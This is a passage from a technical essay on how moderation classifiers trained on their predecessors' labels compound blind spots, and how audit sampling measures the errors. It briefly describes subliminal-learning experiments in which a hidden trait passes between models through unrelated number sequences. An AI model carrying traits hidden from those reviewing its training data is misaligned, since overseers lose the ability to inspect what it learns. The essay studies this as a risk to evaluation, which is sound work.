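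Suppose a visit uncovers a crime 10% of the time in the red area and 11% of the time in the black one. If the urn starts with equal numbers of red and black balls, 52.4% of the new balls will be black on average. Black then becomes more likely to be drawn, which further raises its share of new balls. When the urn is 75% black, 76.7% of new balls are black. The black share of new balls is always slightly higher than the black share of the urn, so in the long run practically every patrol goes to the black area. The records increasingly reflect where the officer went, even though the officer recorded each discovered crime correctly.

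Ensign and colleagues also simulated two areas of Oakland, California, using historical police records and estimates of drug use. The busier area should have received 56.7% of patrols. When the urn model was updated only with crimes that patrols discovered, that area eventually received all the patrols.

Reports from residents weaken the loop because they don't depend on where officers go. Suppose the crime rates in two areas are 10% and 20%, and the system gives reports and discoveries equal weight. The formula in the paper gives the quieter area about 27% of patrols, compared with 33% if patrols were proportional to crime rates. This assumes that residents report crime at its true rate in both areas.

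User reports can play the same part in moderation, but members who use a code have little reason to report it. Platforms may also give reports less influence than they once did. Meta explains in *How Meta prioritizes content for review* (2024) that its reviewers used to spend most of their time on reported posts, many of them harmless or minor. Its software now ranks posts by severity, speed of spread and likelihood of breaking the rules, and it decides some reports by itself. Meta trains its technology on every reviewer decision. The ranking makes sense for limiting harm, and it gives reviewers more violations to label. But a slow-spreading coded threat that the software scores as harmless would rank near the bottom on all three measures.

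Ensign and colleagues fix the loop by discarding crime records in proportion to how often police visit an area. If 90% of patrols go to one area, the system drops 90% of the crimes discovered there and only 10% of those discovered in the other. Their urn model then converges to the true ratio of crime rates. Like inverse probability weighting, this works because officers still occasionally visit the less patrolled area. Under a fixed review threshold, moderators never see the posts that score below it, so neither method can correct for them.

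### A high human share with nobody looking

The human share, *h*, can be high overall but zero for some kinds of post. Suppose people write half of a platform's 100,000 new labels in each generation, but the classifier labels all 1,000 posts that mention sending flowers. Suppose also that each training run adds one percentage point of bias. Among posts where people supply half the labels, the bias levels off at about 2 points. Among the flower posts, it reaches 11 points after ten further generations and keeps rising. The average over all posts is then about 2.1 points, which barely reveals the problem.

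Even having humans supply every training label may not help. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) models a platform that trains only on reviewers' verdicts, which are assumed to be always right. In one example, half of the text posts and 95% of the videos are harmful. The platform already has good estimates for text but no labels for videos. Text posts stay relevant 96 times as long as videos, so a harmful one can do damage for longer, and the platform lets more text posts into the review queue. Reviewers always take the next post from whichever type has more waiting.

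The queue of text posts is always longer, so the videos wait, and almost certainly nobody ever reviews one. Without labels, the classifier has no evidence against videos and keeps them all. A platform that removed unfamiliar posts by default would have the reverse problem if 95% of the videos were harmless.

This happens even though the admission rule is "optimistic", which means it uses a high estimate of how useful a review would be when a post's type is uncertain. The rule counts only the benefit of reviewing the current post, and leaves out that a few labelled videos would correct the decisions on all later ones. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies a similar problem with language models, where the system again learns only from queries it passes to experts, and only after the experts have worked through the queue.

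Averages may hide such gaps in real companies too. The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that the 90% target applies to specific content formats. If those formats supply training data, the human share of their labels could fall close to zero while the company-wide share stayed much higher.

### Selecting for quality against a narrow reference

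Selection meant to keep the best examples can also narrow the range of the training data. Model collapse is less likely if developers keep their old data and add generated data to it. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) shows that this protection can fail if they add only the generated examples that resemble a narrow reference collection.

Their proof uses a multidimensional bell curve. In each generation, a model estimates the centre and spread of the data, generates new points, and adds those closest to a preferred target. The old points stay in the pool, but the selected ones increasingly outnumber them, and the spread shrinks towards zero. The variance falls at least as fast as *t*^−ψ, up to a constant factor, where *t* is the number of generations and ψ is positive. This rate is slower than exponential. With ψ = 0.5, for instance,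 *t*^−ψ is one-tenth after 100 generations.

The researchers then trained image generators for ten rounds, choosing a quarter of the generated images each time. Ten parties each held a skewed collection of real images as a reference. The table shows the distance between generated and real images, measured by the standard FID score, where lower is better.

| How images were chosen | CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | STL-10 (animals and vehicles) | CelebA (faces) |
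|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 106 | 95 | 96 |
| Closest to the centres of clusters (K-means) | 102 | 89 | 87 |
| Closest to the average real image (CenterMatch) | 116 | 111 | 87 |
| Best match to the variation in real images (CovMatch) | 115 | 131 | 92 |
| Scored against all ten parties' collections | 71 | 65 | 69 |

On CIFAR-10 and STL-10, two collections of animal and vehicle images, two of the three standard methods did worse than choosing at random. All three beat random choice on faces, perhaps because faces share so much structure that even a skewed reference is useful. By a separate measure, of diversity, all three methods gave less varied images than random choice on CIFAR-10, but none did on STL-10.

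Like other results on model collapse, these matter mainly for pipelines such as BingoGuard's. If a team kept only the generated threats most similar to those it already knew, it could lose the unusual ones even as each remaining example looked better. The last row suggests a remedy: comparing candidates with material from several communities or languages. The paper's technique does this without the parties sharing their raw data.

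### Reviewing posts that nobody flagged

A platform can get labels for some of the posts that would otherwise go unreviewed by sending people a random sample of those its classifier passed. This is a form of exploration, which means spending some effort where the current model predicts little reward, in case the model is wrong. Random sampling gives every passed post some chance of a human label, which inverse probability weighting requires.

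Reviewing randomly chosen passed posts takes a lot of time for each harmful post found. In the earlier example of 10,000 posts, the classifier passed 9,920, of which 40 were harmful. Reviewers would have to read an average of 248 passed posts to find one harmful one, compared with 1.3 flagged posts. At the 35 to 80 seconds per video that Chen and colleagues report for TikTok's annotators, finding each miss would take 2.4 to 5.5 hours. That leaves reviewers less time for posts that are probably dangerous, which then stay up longer.

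However, one discovery can lead to many labels. Once a reviewer recognises a threat about flowers, moderators can search for the phrase and review the other posts that use it. Random review only has to find the first example, and the targeted search that follows takes much less work.

Every post needs some chance of review, but the chances needn't be equal. A platform might review 20% of the posts just below its threshold and 1% of the rest, with a higher rate for languages in which it has few labels. It would then count each reviewed post from the 1% group 100 times in training and each from the 20% group five times. The drawback is that a reviewer's mistake in the 1% group also counts 100 times.

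Posts that the classifier removes automatically need random review as well. Lykouris and Weng describe a common two-threshold arrangement, in which the platform removes posts that score above the upper threshold, keeps those below the lower one, and sends only the posts in between to human reviewers. Without random review, successors get no human labels for the posts the classifier was most confident about removing or keeping, except through appeals or user reports.

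Lykouris and Weng propose a form of exploration that needs fewer reviews. Their system keeps a separate queue for learning, which holds at most one post at a time, and reviewers always take that post first. A post enters the queue only if the platform can't yet tell whether posts of that type are harmful on average. Videos would therefore get labels early on, until the estimate was clear enough. The maximum number of these extra reviews grows in proportion to the number of types, but only with the logarithm of time. Increasing the number of periods from one million to two million would raise it by about 5%.

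The saving depends on each type of post staying as harmful as it was. Once the system has enough labels to judge that posts about flowers are acceptable on average, it stops sending them to the learning queue. If forum members later start using talk of flowers as a threat, the queue won't include those posts. Reviewing a constant random share of all posts wastes more effort on harmless categories, but it continues to include posts about flowers after their meaning has changed.

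## Why agreement between generations does not show accuracy

A close match between a new classifier's verdicts and its predecessor's labels can be falsely reassuring, because both classifiers may make the same mistakes. If both allow every threat that mentions flowers, their verdicts on those posts will match but will all be wrong. Comparing verdicts with labels takes almost no effort, while people need hours to find each threat that a classifier has missed.

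Suppose two classifiers each judge 90% of posts correctly. If their errors are independent, both are right on 81% of posts and both are wrong on 1%, so they agree on 82%. If their errors are identical, they agree on every post, although neither is any more accurate. When there are only two possible verdicts, the share of posts on which two classifiers agree is:

agreement = 1 − *e*₁ − *e*₂ + 2*c*

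Here *e*₁ and *e*₂ are the two classifiers' error rates, and *c* is the share of posts that both get wrong. If the error rates stay the same, agreement can rise only when the classifiers share more errors.

### When the predecessor writes the answer key

An evaluation is circular when the test labels come from the same lineage as the classifier being tested. The table compares four possible successors to a classifier that is 90% accurate, on 100 posts that the predecessor labelled.

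| Successor | Old errors corrected | New errors | True accuracy | Score against the predecessor's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 0 of 10 | 0 | 90% | 100% |
| Corrects half the errors | 5 of 10 | 0 | 95% | 95% |
| Keeps the errors and adds more | 0 of 10 | 5 | 85% | 95% |
| Perfect classifier | 10 of 10 | 0 | 100% | 90% |

If a classifier mislabels 10% of posts and its possible successors are scored by how often they agree with it, a perfect successor would score 90% and an exact copy would score 100%. A successor that scored 95% could have halved the error rate to 5% or raised it to 15%. A team that always deploys the candidate with the highest score therefore favors candidates that repeat the last generation's mistakes.

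In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found the same effect when they scored multiple-choice answers against a judge model's answers instead of the true ones. This scoring overrated models less accurate than the judge, especially those from the same company as the judge, and underrated more accurate models.

### Protect: a teacher that relabelled the test set

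*Protect* (Avinash, Pareek and Hada, 2025) describes a guard model from the company FutureAGI that checks text, images and audio for toxicity, sexism, privacy violations and prompt injection (attempts to override a chatbot's instructions). The team collected existing datasets and converted their labels to "Passed" or "Failed". Manual audits suggested that many labels reflected keywords rather than meaning, so the team had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reason about each item and propose a new label.

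Gemini's labels differed from 20.9% of the 48,218 text labels and 20.3% of the 17,004 image labels. For text, 9,738 labels changed from Failed to Passed and 341 from Passed to Failed. The team describes this as correcting many false alarms. A speech model generated the audio clips from the texts, and each clip took the label of its text, so a wrong change to a text label would also affect its audio version.

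It is unclear how many of these changes the team applied. Its stated policy for images was to keep every Failed label, but its statistics list 2,104 images that moved from Failed to Passed. The figures may therefore include Gemini proposals that the team rejected. For text, the policy allowed changes in both directions. If the team accepted them all, it removed between a third and a half of the labels that marked a text as a violation, depending on whether its published class counts describe the data before or after relabelling.

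The changes may well have been corrections, since keyword labels produce false alarms and a strong reasoning model should catch many of them. But a teacher model that applied the policy too leniently would also change thousands of labels from Failed to Passed and very few from Passed to Failed.

Avinash and colleagues report only one check, a series of "qualitative audits" in which they reviewed samples of Gemini's proposals themselves. They don't give the sample size or the rate at which they agreed with the proposals. They also cite earlier research in which about 5% of posts were mislabelled when annotators ignored the context. That supports the idea that the original labels contained errors, but 5% is only a quarter of the share of labels that Gemini proposed changing.

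Some of the original labels also came from people, not keyword tagging. The sources include WildGuardTest, where three people judged each item, and ToxicChat, which people also labelled. Avinash and colleagues don't break down the changes by dataset, so Gemini could have overruled careful human judgments as well as crude keyword labels. They publish no independent evidence that the changes corrected errors. The Qwen3Guard team, by contrast, compared its first model labels with a human-labelled validation set.

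The test set has the same problem. Gemini evidently reviewed the test labels too, since the totals in the relabelling statistics equal the training and test items combined. Avinash and colleagues excluded Gemini from their comparison of guard models because it had been the teacher, but they included Protect, which had been trained on Gemini's labels.

On prompt injection, Protect reached 97.2% accuracy, compared with 88.5% for WildGuard and 85.5% for GPT-4.1. Protect may be better at detecting these attacks, or it may have learned to match Gemini's judgments about what counts as one. The toxicity results give more reason to trust the labels, because GPT-4.1, a model from another developer, came within 0.1 points of Protect's 97.5%. Labels that GPT-4.1 reproduces so well can't be mere quirks of Gemini, but the two models could still misread the policy in the same way.

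One test item is a story in which a man agrees to act like a baby for a friend's amusement, and the two fall in love. Gemini described the story as containing no explicit sex, hate speech or violence, but labelled it Failed for toxicity because it romanticised an unequal relationship. Many moderators would probably pass the story, but a guard model that did so would be marked wrong because Gemini's label is the answer key.

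Benchmarks labelled by vote can be circular too. For *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), a guard for AI agents, two models checked the training labels, and the same two joined five others to label the test items by majority vote. If the original two make the same mistake on a test item, the majority label will be wrong if just two of the other five also make it. The developers removed test items that closely resembled training items, which prevents memorised answers from inflating the score but doesn't correct mistakes that the labelling models share.

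A circular benchmark can also be hard for outsiders to examine. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) scores seven guard models, including Qwen3Guard and YuFeng-XGuard, against reference labels built with four model judges. The code release omits those judges and their prompts, so other researchers can't use it to rerun the labelling.

### Where WildGuard's labels came from

A team can also make its evaluation circular by accident if it doesn't know who labelled its data. WildGuardTrain, the training set for WildGuard, is a good example because many later guards have used it. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) gives enough detail to trace all 86,759 items.

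| Type of item | Number | Source of the label |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic prompts, about half with responses | 71,879 | The instructions given to the generating model, with GPT-4 labels used to filter and re-sort items |
| Items built around complex responses | 3,501 | The instructions given to GPT-4, which wrote the responses |
| Prompts from real chatbot users | 1,888 | OpenAI's moderation classifier |
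| Prompts written by annotators | 9,491 | GPT-4 |

People checked a sample of 500 GPT-4 labels and agreed with 92% of those for harmful prompts, 82% for harmful responses and 95% for refusals. This is useful evidence of quality, and some disagreements were probably human mistakes. But the sample was small, and the labels in the training set still came from models.

WildGuardTest can more fairly be called human-labelled. Three people judged each of its 1,725 prompt-response pairs, and the majority vote set the label. Their agreement was moderate on harm (Fleiss' kappa of 0.55 for prompts and 0.50 for responses) and higher on refusals (0.72). Rao and colleagues then ran GPT-4 on the test set and re-inspected the items where GPT-4's label differed from the human majority's.

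That last check could correct mistakes in the human labels, but only those GPT-4 didn't also make. Suppose the human labels were wrong on 60 of 1,000 items and GPT-4 made the same mistake on 20 of them. Re-inspection could correct up to 40 labels. The other 20 would stay wrong, and a guard trained on GPT-4's labels would be scored as correct when it repeated them.

GLiGuard's developers reused WildGuardTrain's labels. Their paper describes these labels as human-annotated, and their launch post refers to "87,000 human-annotated examples". Both descriptions are wrong, because GPT-4 assigned or helped filter most of the labels.

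WildGuardTrain's labels are easy to mistake for human ones because it belongs to the same collection, WildGuardMix, as WildGuardTest. Ai2, which released the collection, uses "human-annotated" only for the test set. The term "annotator-written" can also mislead, because it means that people wrote the prompts, while GPT-4 labelled them. When a later paper calls the training data "human-annotated", a team that reads only that paper has no reason to look for GPT-4's mistakes.

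*Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) trains one version of its guard on WildGuardMix, with guidance from a teacher model trained on the same data. A mistake in WildGuardMix could therefore reach the new guard both directly and through its teacher. The two models could then agree because they learned from the same wrong label, so their agreement would not be independent evidence that the label is correct.

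The GLiGuard paper also looks for mistakes in its test labels by examining items on which the guard disagrees with the benchmark. It gives convincing examples, including a request to find a hit man that the benchmark labeled safe, and concludes that the guard's real false alarm rate is lower than its score suggests. But because it examines only disagreements, it cannot find items that the guard and the benchmark both get wrong, which are counted as correct and raise the guard's score.

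### How often language models make the same mistakes

Different models would be a strong check on each other if their mistakes were independent. Kim and colleagues tested whether they are, using answers from more than 350 language models. On one set of questions with three wrong options each, two models that both erred chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models. Each pattern held after controlling for the other.

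With only two labels, two models that are both wrong always agree, so a better measure is how often they err on the same items. Researchers often turn this into a number of effective votes:

effective votes = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models judged how pairs of sentences related to each other. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, on a scale where 0 means the models err independently and 1 means they err on exactly the same items. At that correlation, the nine models were worth only 2.18 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Adding more models of the same kind would help little, because even an unlimited number with that correlation would be worth less than 2.6 votes.

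Two other measurements come closer to moderation. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) compared panels of models with groups of human annotators. By one measure, a panel was worth 2.84 people on 1,000 items from Civil Comments, a dataset used in research on toxic comments. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that six leading commercial models were worth 1.96 votes on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of judgements about the safety of chatbot answers. Both experiments show that models share errors when judging harmful content, though neither follows guard models from one generation to the next.

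Models can agree closely even when they have misunderstood the task. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models classified students' difficulties in 100 excerpts from maths tutoring. Agreement (kappa) was 0.76 to 0.78 between pairs of models, but only 0.52 to 0.60 between each model and the human consensus. Someone who saw only the agreement between models could have concluded that the labels were reliable.

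A vote among models may be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but nobody could have identified which one without an answer key.

Other panels have done well. *Composition, Not Conversation* (2026) used eleven models to judge whether an answer matched a known correct one. Two people labelled 400 of the conversations without seeing the votes, and the panel's verdict was right on 96.0% of them, compared with 92.5% for the best single judge. When the panel was unanimous, it was right 99.1% of the time. This task was easier than applying a moderation policy because the judges had a reference answer. Even so, human labels were needed to show that the panel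 was reliable.

A consensus can also rank models correctly when most of them are right. In *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026), models read the direction of symbols on eye charts, and their agreement with the consensus had a correlation of 0.998 with their true accuracy. The exception was a chart on which every symbol pointed right. The models tended to guess "right" anyway, so they could agree on the correct answer without reading the chart.

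### Preference leakage and subliminal learning

A judge can also favour the models it helped to train. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each write answers to 30,000 prompts and trained a separate student model on each set. GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama then judged the students' answers against each other.

The leakage score measures how much better a student does when its own teacher is the judge. If GPT-4o gave its student 60% of the wins and Gemini gave the same student 40%, GPT-4o's figure would be 20% above their average of 50%. The score for a pair of teachers is the mean of this excess for their two students.

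With Mistral-7B as the student, the average score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini but about zero for GPT-4o and Llama, so leakage is common but not inevitable. In further tests with GPT-4o and Gemini, the score stayed at 19% to 22% when the training data came from a model that had learned from the judge. It fell to 8.9% when the judge was closely related to the model that generated the data, as GPT-4 Turbo is to GPT-4o, and to 2.8% when the judge was a more distantly related model from the same company.

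These results concern chatbot answers, and the main mechanism behind them may not apply to classifiers. Much of the leakage seems to come from style. When Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers to remove stylistic habits, the leakage score for one pair of judges fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. A guard that outputs only "safe" or "unsafe" has no style that could bias a judge. The risk is greater for guards that also write explanations, if a related model grades those explanations.

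*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes subliminal learning experiments in which Cloud and colleagues (2025) told a language model to be obsessed with something, such as cats, and had it continue sequences of numbers. A student with the same base model, trained on those numbers, sometimes acquired the obsession, although the data never mentioned cats. If unrelated numbers can carry a trait between such models, reading the training data may not reveal everything a successor will learn from it.

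This suggests a risk for moderation but doesn't demonstrate one. The experiments used generated text, which carries much more information per item than safe and unsafe labels. The 2026 paper also attributes the effect to LoRA, which trains small added components while leaving the original model unchanged. Protect was trained with LoRA, but its base model was Gemma 3n and its teacher was Gemini, so the experiments don't closely match Protect's case either.

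### What a second developer's model adds

Using a second model from another developer usually helps, but less than it would if the two models' errors were independent. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 model judges to label shopping products, reports an error correlation of 0.53 between models in the same family and 0.34 between models from different families. The table applies these correlations to two moderation classifiers that are each 90% accurate, assuming that a team accepts every label on which the classifiers agree.

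| Correlation between errors | Posts on which they agree | Accepted labels that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 82.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.34 (different families) | 88.1% | 4.6% |
| 0.53 (same family) | 91.5% | 6.3% |
| 1 (identical errors) | 100% | 10.0% |

The model from another family cuts the error rate among accepted labels from 10% to 4.6%, a worthwhile gain. But a team that assumed the models' errors were independent would expect 1.2% and underestimate its errors by a factor of nearly four. The team with the highest agreement would also have the largest number of wrong labels.

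Models from different companies can still make many of the same mistakes. On RewardBench, a set of paired chatbot answers, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies, about the same as the 0.40 between versions of Gemini. Five open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, were less accurate than the six leading models but made different mistakes. Adding them to the panel raised its value from 1.88 to 3.83 independent votes on RewardBench, and from 1.96 to 3.11 on the safety dataset.

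The second model is most useful when it disagrees with the first. If there are only two possible labels, a disagreement means that one model is wrong, which is a good reason to send the post to a person. Agreement is some evidence that the label is right, but how much depends on how often both models make the same mistake, and a team can measure that only with labels that came from neither model.

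An average correlation between models' errors can also hide shared mistakes on the posts that matter most. Two companies' models might have largely independent errors on open threats but both pass every threat that uses flowers as a code. A second model would catch the mistake if its training data explained the code. If neither model has encountered the code, the team sees two matching verdicts of "acceptable", just as it would for a post about a real bouquet.

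## Using human samples to measure and correct errors

To learn how often two models make the same mistake, a team needs people to label posts that both models passed. The team can get these labels by drawing an audit sample from all of the platform's traffic, with a known probability of selecting each post. The classifier's score may affect a post's chance of selection but must never reduce it to zero.

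The team should draw the sample from a record of everything users posted, made before any filter acted. A sample of the posts still on the platform would leave out those the classifier removed, including any it removed by mistake. The team also has to decide whether to count posts or views. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) explains that Pinterest counts views, so a post with a million views counts a million times as much as a post with one. Counting views is a good way to measure what users experience, but for checking training labels it makes more sense to count each post once, because each normally gives the successor one example.

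### An audit of a million items

Suppose a classifier handles a million items in a month and flags 10,000 of them. The team picks 500 flagged items at random, and people judge 400 of them harmful. It also picks 3,000 of the 990,000 unflagged items, and people judge three harmful.

| | Items | Checked | Harmful among those checked | Weight of each checked item | Estimated harmful items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
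| Flagged | 10,000 | 500 | 400 | 20 | 8,000 |
| Unflagged | 990,000 | 3,000 | 3 | 330 | 990 |

Each weight is the inverse of an item's chance of selection, which was one in 20 for flagged items and one in 330 for unflagged ones. The general formula for inverse probability weighting is:

estimated number of harmful items = Σ *yᵢ*/*πᵢ*

The sum runs over the checked items, where *yᵢ* is 1 if people judged item *i* harmful and 0 otherwise, and *πᵢ* is the item's chance of selection.

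Precision is 80%, and estimated recall is 8,000 / (8,000 + 990), or 89%. Without the weights, the team would see 400 of 403 harmful items flagged and conclude that recall was above 99%.

The recall estimate depends heavily on three items. A fourth would have lowered it to 86%. A 95% confidence interval for a count of three runs from about 0.6 to 8.8, or between 200 and 2,900 missed items in the month. Recall could therefore be from roughly 73% to 98%, even if the figure of 8,000 were exact. Checking more flagged items would hardly help, because the uncertainty in the 8,000 figure changes recall by less than half a point.

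Even if a check of unflagged items finds no misses, many could remain. If a share *p* of the unflagged items is harmful, the chance of finding none among *n* checked items is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. The 95% upper limit on the miss rate is therefore about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. With 3,000 checks, the limit is 0.1%, or 990 missed items, so recall could still be as low as 89%. With only 300 checks in one language, up to 1% of the unflagged posts in that language could be harmful.

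Reviewers' own mistakes can also distort such a small count. If reviewers wrongly judge one acceptable item in 1,000 to be harmful, 3,000 checks will produce about three false misses, as many as the whole audit found. Dobi and colleagues give a formula for this effect. If the true prevalence is θ, and a labeller catches a share *r* of harmful items and wrongly flags a share *f* of acceptable ones, then:

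measured prevalence = *r*θ + *f*(1 − θ)

When θ and *f* are both 0.1%, about half of the measured violations are false. A team can solve the equation for θ, but estimating *f* well requires careful labels on many acceptable items. In a small audit, it is easier to have an expert recheck every apparent miss. This removes the false ones but doesn't recover harmful items that the reviewers passed.

### Choosing which items people check

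In a simple random sample, every item has the same chance of selection. The design is hard to get wrong, but reviewers spend most of their time on acceptable posts. A simple random sample of 3,500 from the million items would include only about 35 flagged ones, so the margin of error on precision would be about 13 percentage points instead of 3.5. The estimate of misses would be about as good as before, because nearly all the sampled items would still be unflagged.

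Score-stratified sampling groups items by score and samples each group at its own rate. Suppose 800 of the 990 misses are among the 40,000 items that scored just below the threshold, and the other 190 are among the remaining 950,000. Checking 3,000 unflagged items at random estimates the total number of misses with a standard error of about 570. Checking 900 items near the threshold and 2,100 of the rest reduces the standard error to about 350. A simple random sample would need 2.7 times as many labels to match that.

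Most of the checks in this efficient design go to the lowest-scoring items. Those 2,100 checks would probably find nothing, and by the rule of three, that group could still contain up to 1,360 misses. Stratifying by score gives a much better count of borderline misses but does little to improve the count of threats the classifier scored as small talk.

*Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2023) tested stratified sampling on a filter that looked for ten keywords in 1.7 million online comments. The filter was nearly 95% accurate but caught only 33% of the toxic comments. Another classifier sorted the comments that passed the filter into groups by score, and the researchers used a small pilot sample from each group to decide where more labels would help most. Of the comments that passed, 4.1% were toxic. At best, stratified sampling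 halved the number of labels needed to estimate that figure to within a fifth of its value. A poor classifier makes the groups less useful but doesn't bias the estimate, because people assign the labels.

Such an estimate needs more labels when misses are rarer. With simple random sampling, the same relative precision takes about 2,200 labels when 4.1% of the passed items are harmful, and about 96,000 when 0.1% are. Wei and colleagues also found that adding more groups didn't help when toxic comments were rarer, because each pilot sample was too small to guide the rest of the checks.

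Uncertainty-based sampling favours the items the model is least sure about. In *Active Statistical Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2024), the uncertainty of a yes-or-no classifier is twice the smaller of *p* and 1 − *p*, where *p* is its score. A post that scores 0.5 has an uncertainty of 1, and a post that scores 0.001 has an uncertainty of 0.002, so the first is 500 times as likely to reach a reviewer. In experiments on surveys, census data and proteins, the method saved, in the best cases, 80% or more of the labels that ordinary random sampling would have needed.

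The method works badly when the model is confidently wrong. Suppose a team can check 3,500 of a million posts and the average uncertainty is 0.02. A coded threat that scores 0.001 has about a one in 2,900 chance of selection. The team will probably never see it, but if they do, it adds about 2,900 to the estimated number of misses. Zrnic and Candès reduce the problem by mixing in uniform sampling, which gives every item the same chance. With an equal mixture, the post would add only about 520.

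In *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025) used a poorly trained model to choose whom to survey about a presidential candidate. Uncertainty-based sampling did worse than choosing people uniformly at random. A mixture of the two methods did better than either alone. They set the mixture by estimating where the model makes its largest errors and allowing for that estimate to be wrong.

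Pinterest's sampling weight for each post is its number of views multiplied by its risk score plus a small constant. The constant gives even the lowest-scoring posts a chance of selection, and a new post without a score gets the day's median. Across three policy areas, using the scores raised the share of violations in the samples by a factor of 6 to 11.

Relying too heavily on the score when sampling can make the estimate less precise. In a simulation, Dobi and colleagues raised the score to the fourth power. Although a fifth of the sampled items were violations, the confidence interval was 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score, because a few items with very large weights dominated the estimate. When they instead made the plain score less accurate, the interval widened by up to 63%, but the estimate stayed unbiased. With correct weighting, a worsening classifier therefore makes the measurement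 less precise but doesn't bias it.

### Combining human labels with model labels

Pinterest has a language model label the daily samples, and people check a random part of them. A small human sample can also correct an estimate based on a much larger set of model labels. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give a general method for this. To estimate the share of harmful posts, the formula is:

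θ̂ = (1/*N*) × Σ *f*(*x̃ⱼ*) − (1/*n*) × Σ (*f*(*xᵢ*) − *yᵢ*)

The first term is the share of *N* posts that the model labels harmful. The second term uses *n* posts that people have also labelled. In that term, *f*(*xᵢ*) is the model's label and *yᵢ* is the human label, so the average difference measures how much the model overstates the share. Subtracting it removes the bias.

Suppose a model labels 1% of a million posts harmful, and people label a separate random sample of 10,000. In that sample, the model wrongly flags 20 posts and misses 10 harmful ones, so it overstates prevalence by 0.1 percentage points. The corrected estimate is 0.9%, with a margin of error of about 0.11 points. The 10,000 human labels alone would give a margin of about 0.19 points, and people would have to label about 29,000 posts to match the corrected estimate's margin.

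The 95% margin is:

1.96 × √(variance of (*f* − *y*)/*n* + variance of *f*/*N*)

The method doesn't require an accurate model, but it has other conditions. The human-labelled posts must be a random sample from the same population as the other posts. If some posts are more likely to be selected than others, the team has to know the selection probabilities and weight each difference between the human and model labels accordingly, as Zrnic and Candès do. The model must not have trained on the human labels used for the correction, because it would look more accurate on those posts than on new ones. The method also treats the human labels as correct, so any bias in them remains in the result.

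The method is less useful when harm is rare. The variance of *f* − *y* is then roughly the model's overall error rate, and the variance of the human labels is roughly the prevalence, so the model's labels help only if the model makes fewer mistakes than there are harmful posts. In the example, a model that is right 99% of the time would make the estimate slightly less precise, because its 1% error rate exceeds the 0.9% prevalence.

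*PPI++* (2023) adds a weight that can reduce the influence of poor model labels, and describes the resulting confidence intervals as always better than those from human labels alone. In *No Free Lunch* (2025), Mani, Xu and colleagues show that this holds only when the human sample is large enough, because the weight is estimated from the same scarce human labels. For normally distributed data, the correlation between model and human labels must exceed 1/√(*n* − 2), which is 0.1 for 102 human labels. They also found that estimating the weight and the prevalence from the same labels tends to make the confidence interval too narrow.

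A team with few human labels may want to use them for both training and correction. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) describes a way to do this. The team trains several models, leaving out a different part of the human labels each time, and measures each model's errors only on the part left out. In the paper's experiments, this gave narrower confidence intervals than setting aside half the labels for training.

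All these methods correct an average without correcting any individual label. If the model passes 200 coded threats in a million posts, a random sample of 10,000 that humans review will contain about two of them. Finding those two moves the estimated prevalence in the right direction, but the other 198 or so stay in the training data labeled "acceptable".

### Finding errors and counting them

To find more examples of harm for correcting labels, a team should sample content that is likely to be harmful. OpenAI's 2022 moderation pipeline did this by having people label items chosen partly by the current model. Estimating how much harm there is, however, requires a sample drawn from all content.

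Markov and colleagues compared their selection method with random sampling. Both versions started with the same 6,000 labelled public examples. In each of three rounds, the current model scored 500,000 production items, the researchers selected about 2,000 of them, and people labelled those. About 40% of the items selected with the model's help were harmful in at least one category, compared with 3.4% of those selected at random. Depending on the category, the method found 10 to 22 times as many harmful examples, with the smallest gain for sexual content involving minors and the largest for hateful threats. Models trained on the items it selected also improved more in every category.

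The items selected by score can't be used to estimate how common each kind of harm is in production. Hateful threats made up 0.67% of them but 0.03% of the random sample, so using the first figure as the prevalence would overstate it 22-fold. Weighting can't make up for the low-scoring items that this selection excludes. The pipeline also included some items chosen at random, which could have supported an estimate if OpenAI had kept them separate, but it pooled all the items and reweighted them to make the training data more varied.

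OpenAI's quality checks on its annotators had a similar gap. For each category, auditors rechecked ten items that annotators labelled harmful and ten that the model scored above 0.5. This was a sensible way to catch careless labels in rare categories, and Markov and colleagues found it more useful than auditing at random. But a coded threat could not enter either group if the annotator labelled it harmless and the model scored it at 0.5 or below.

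In *TAR on Social Media*, Yang, Lewis and Frieder (2021) borrowed a method that lawyers use to search for evidence in large collections of documents. A model repeatedly chose which comments people should review next, which reduced the review effort needed to find 80% of the abusive ones by 20% to 55%. The researchers knew when they had reached 80% because every comment already had a label. They point out that in real use, a moderation team would need a separate random sample to estimate recall, the share of abusive comments found.

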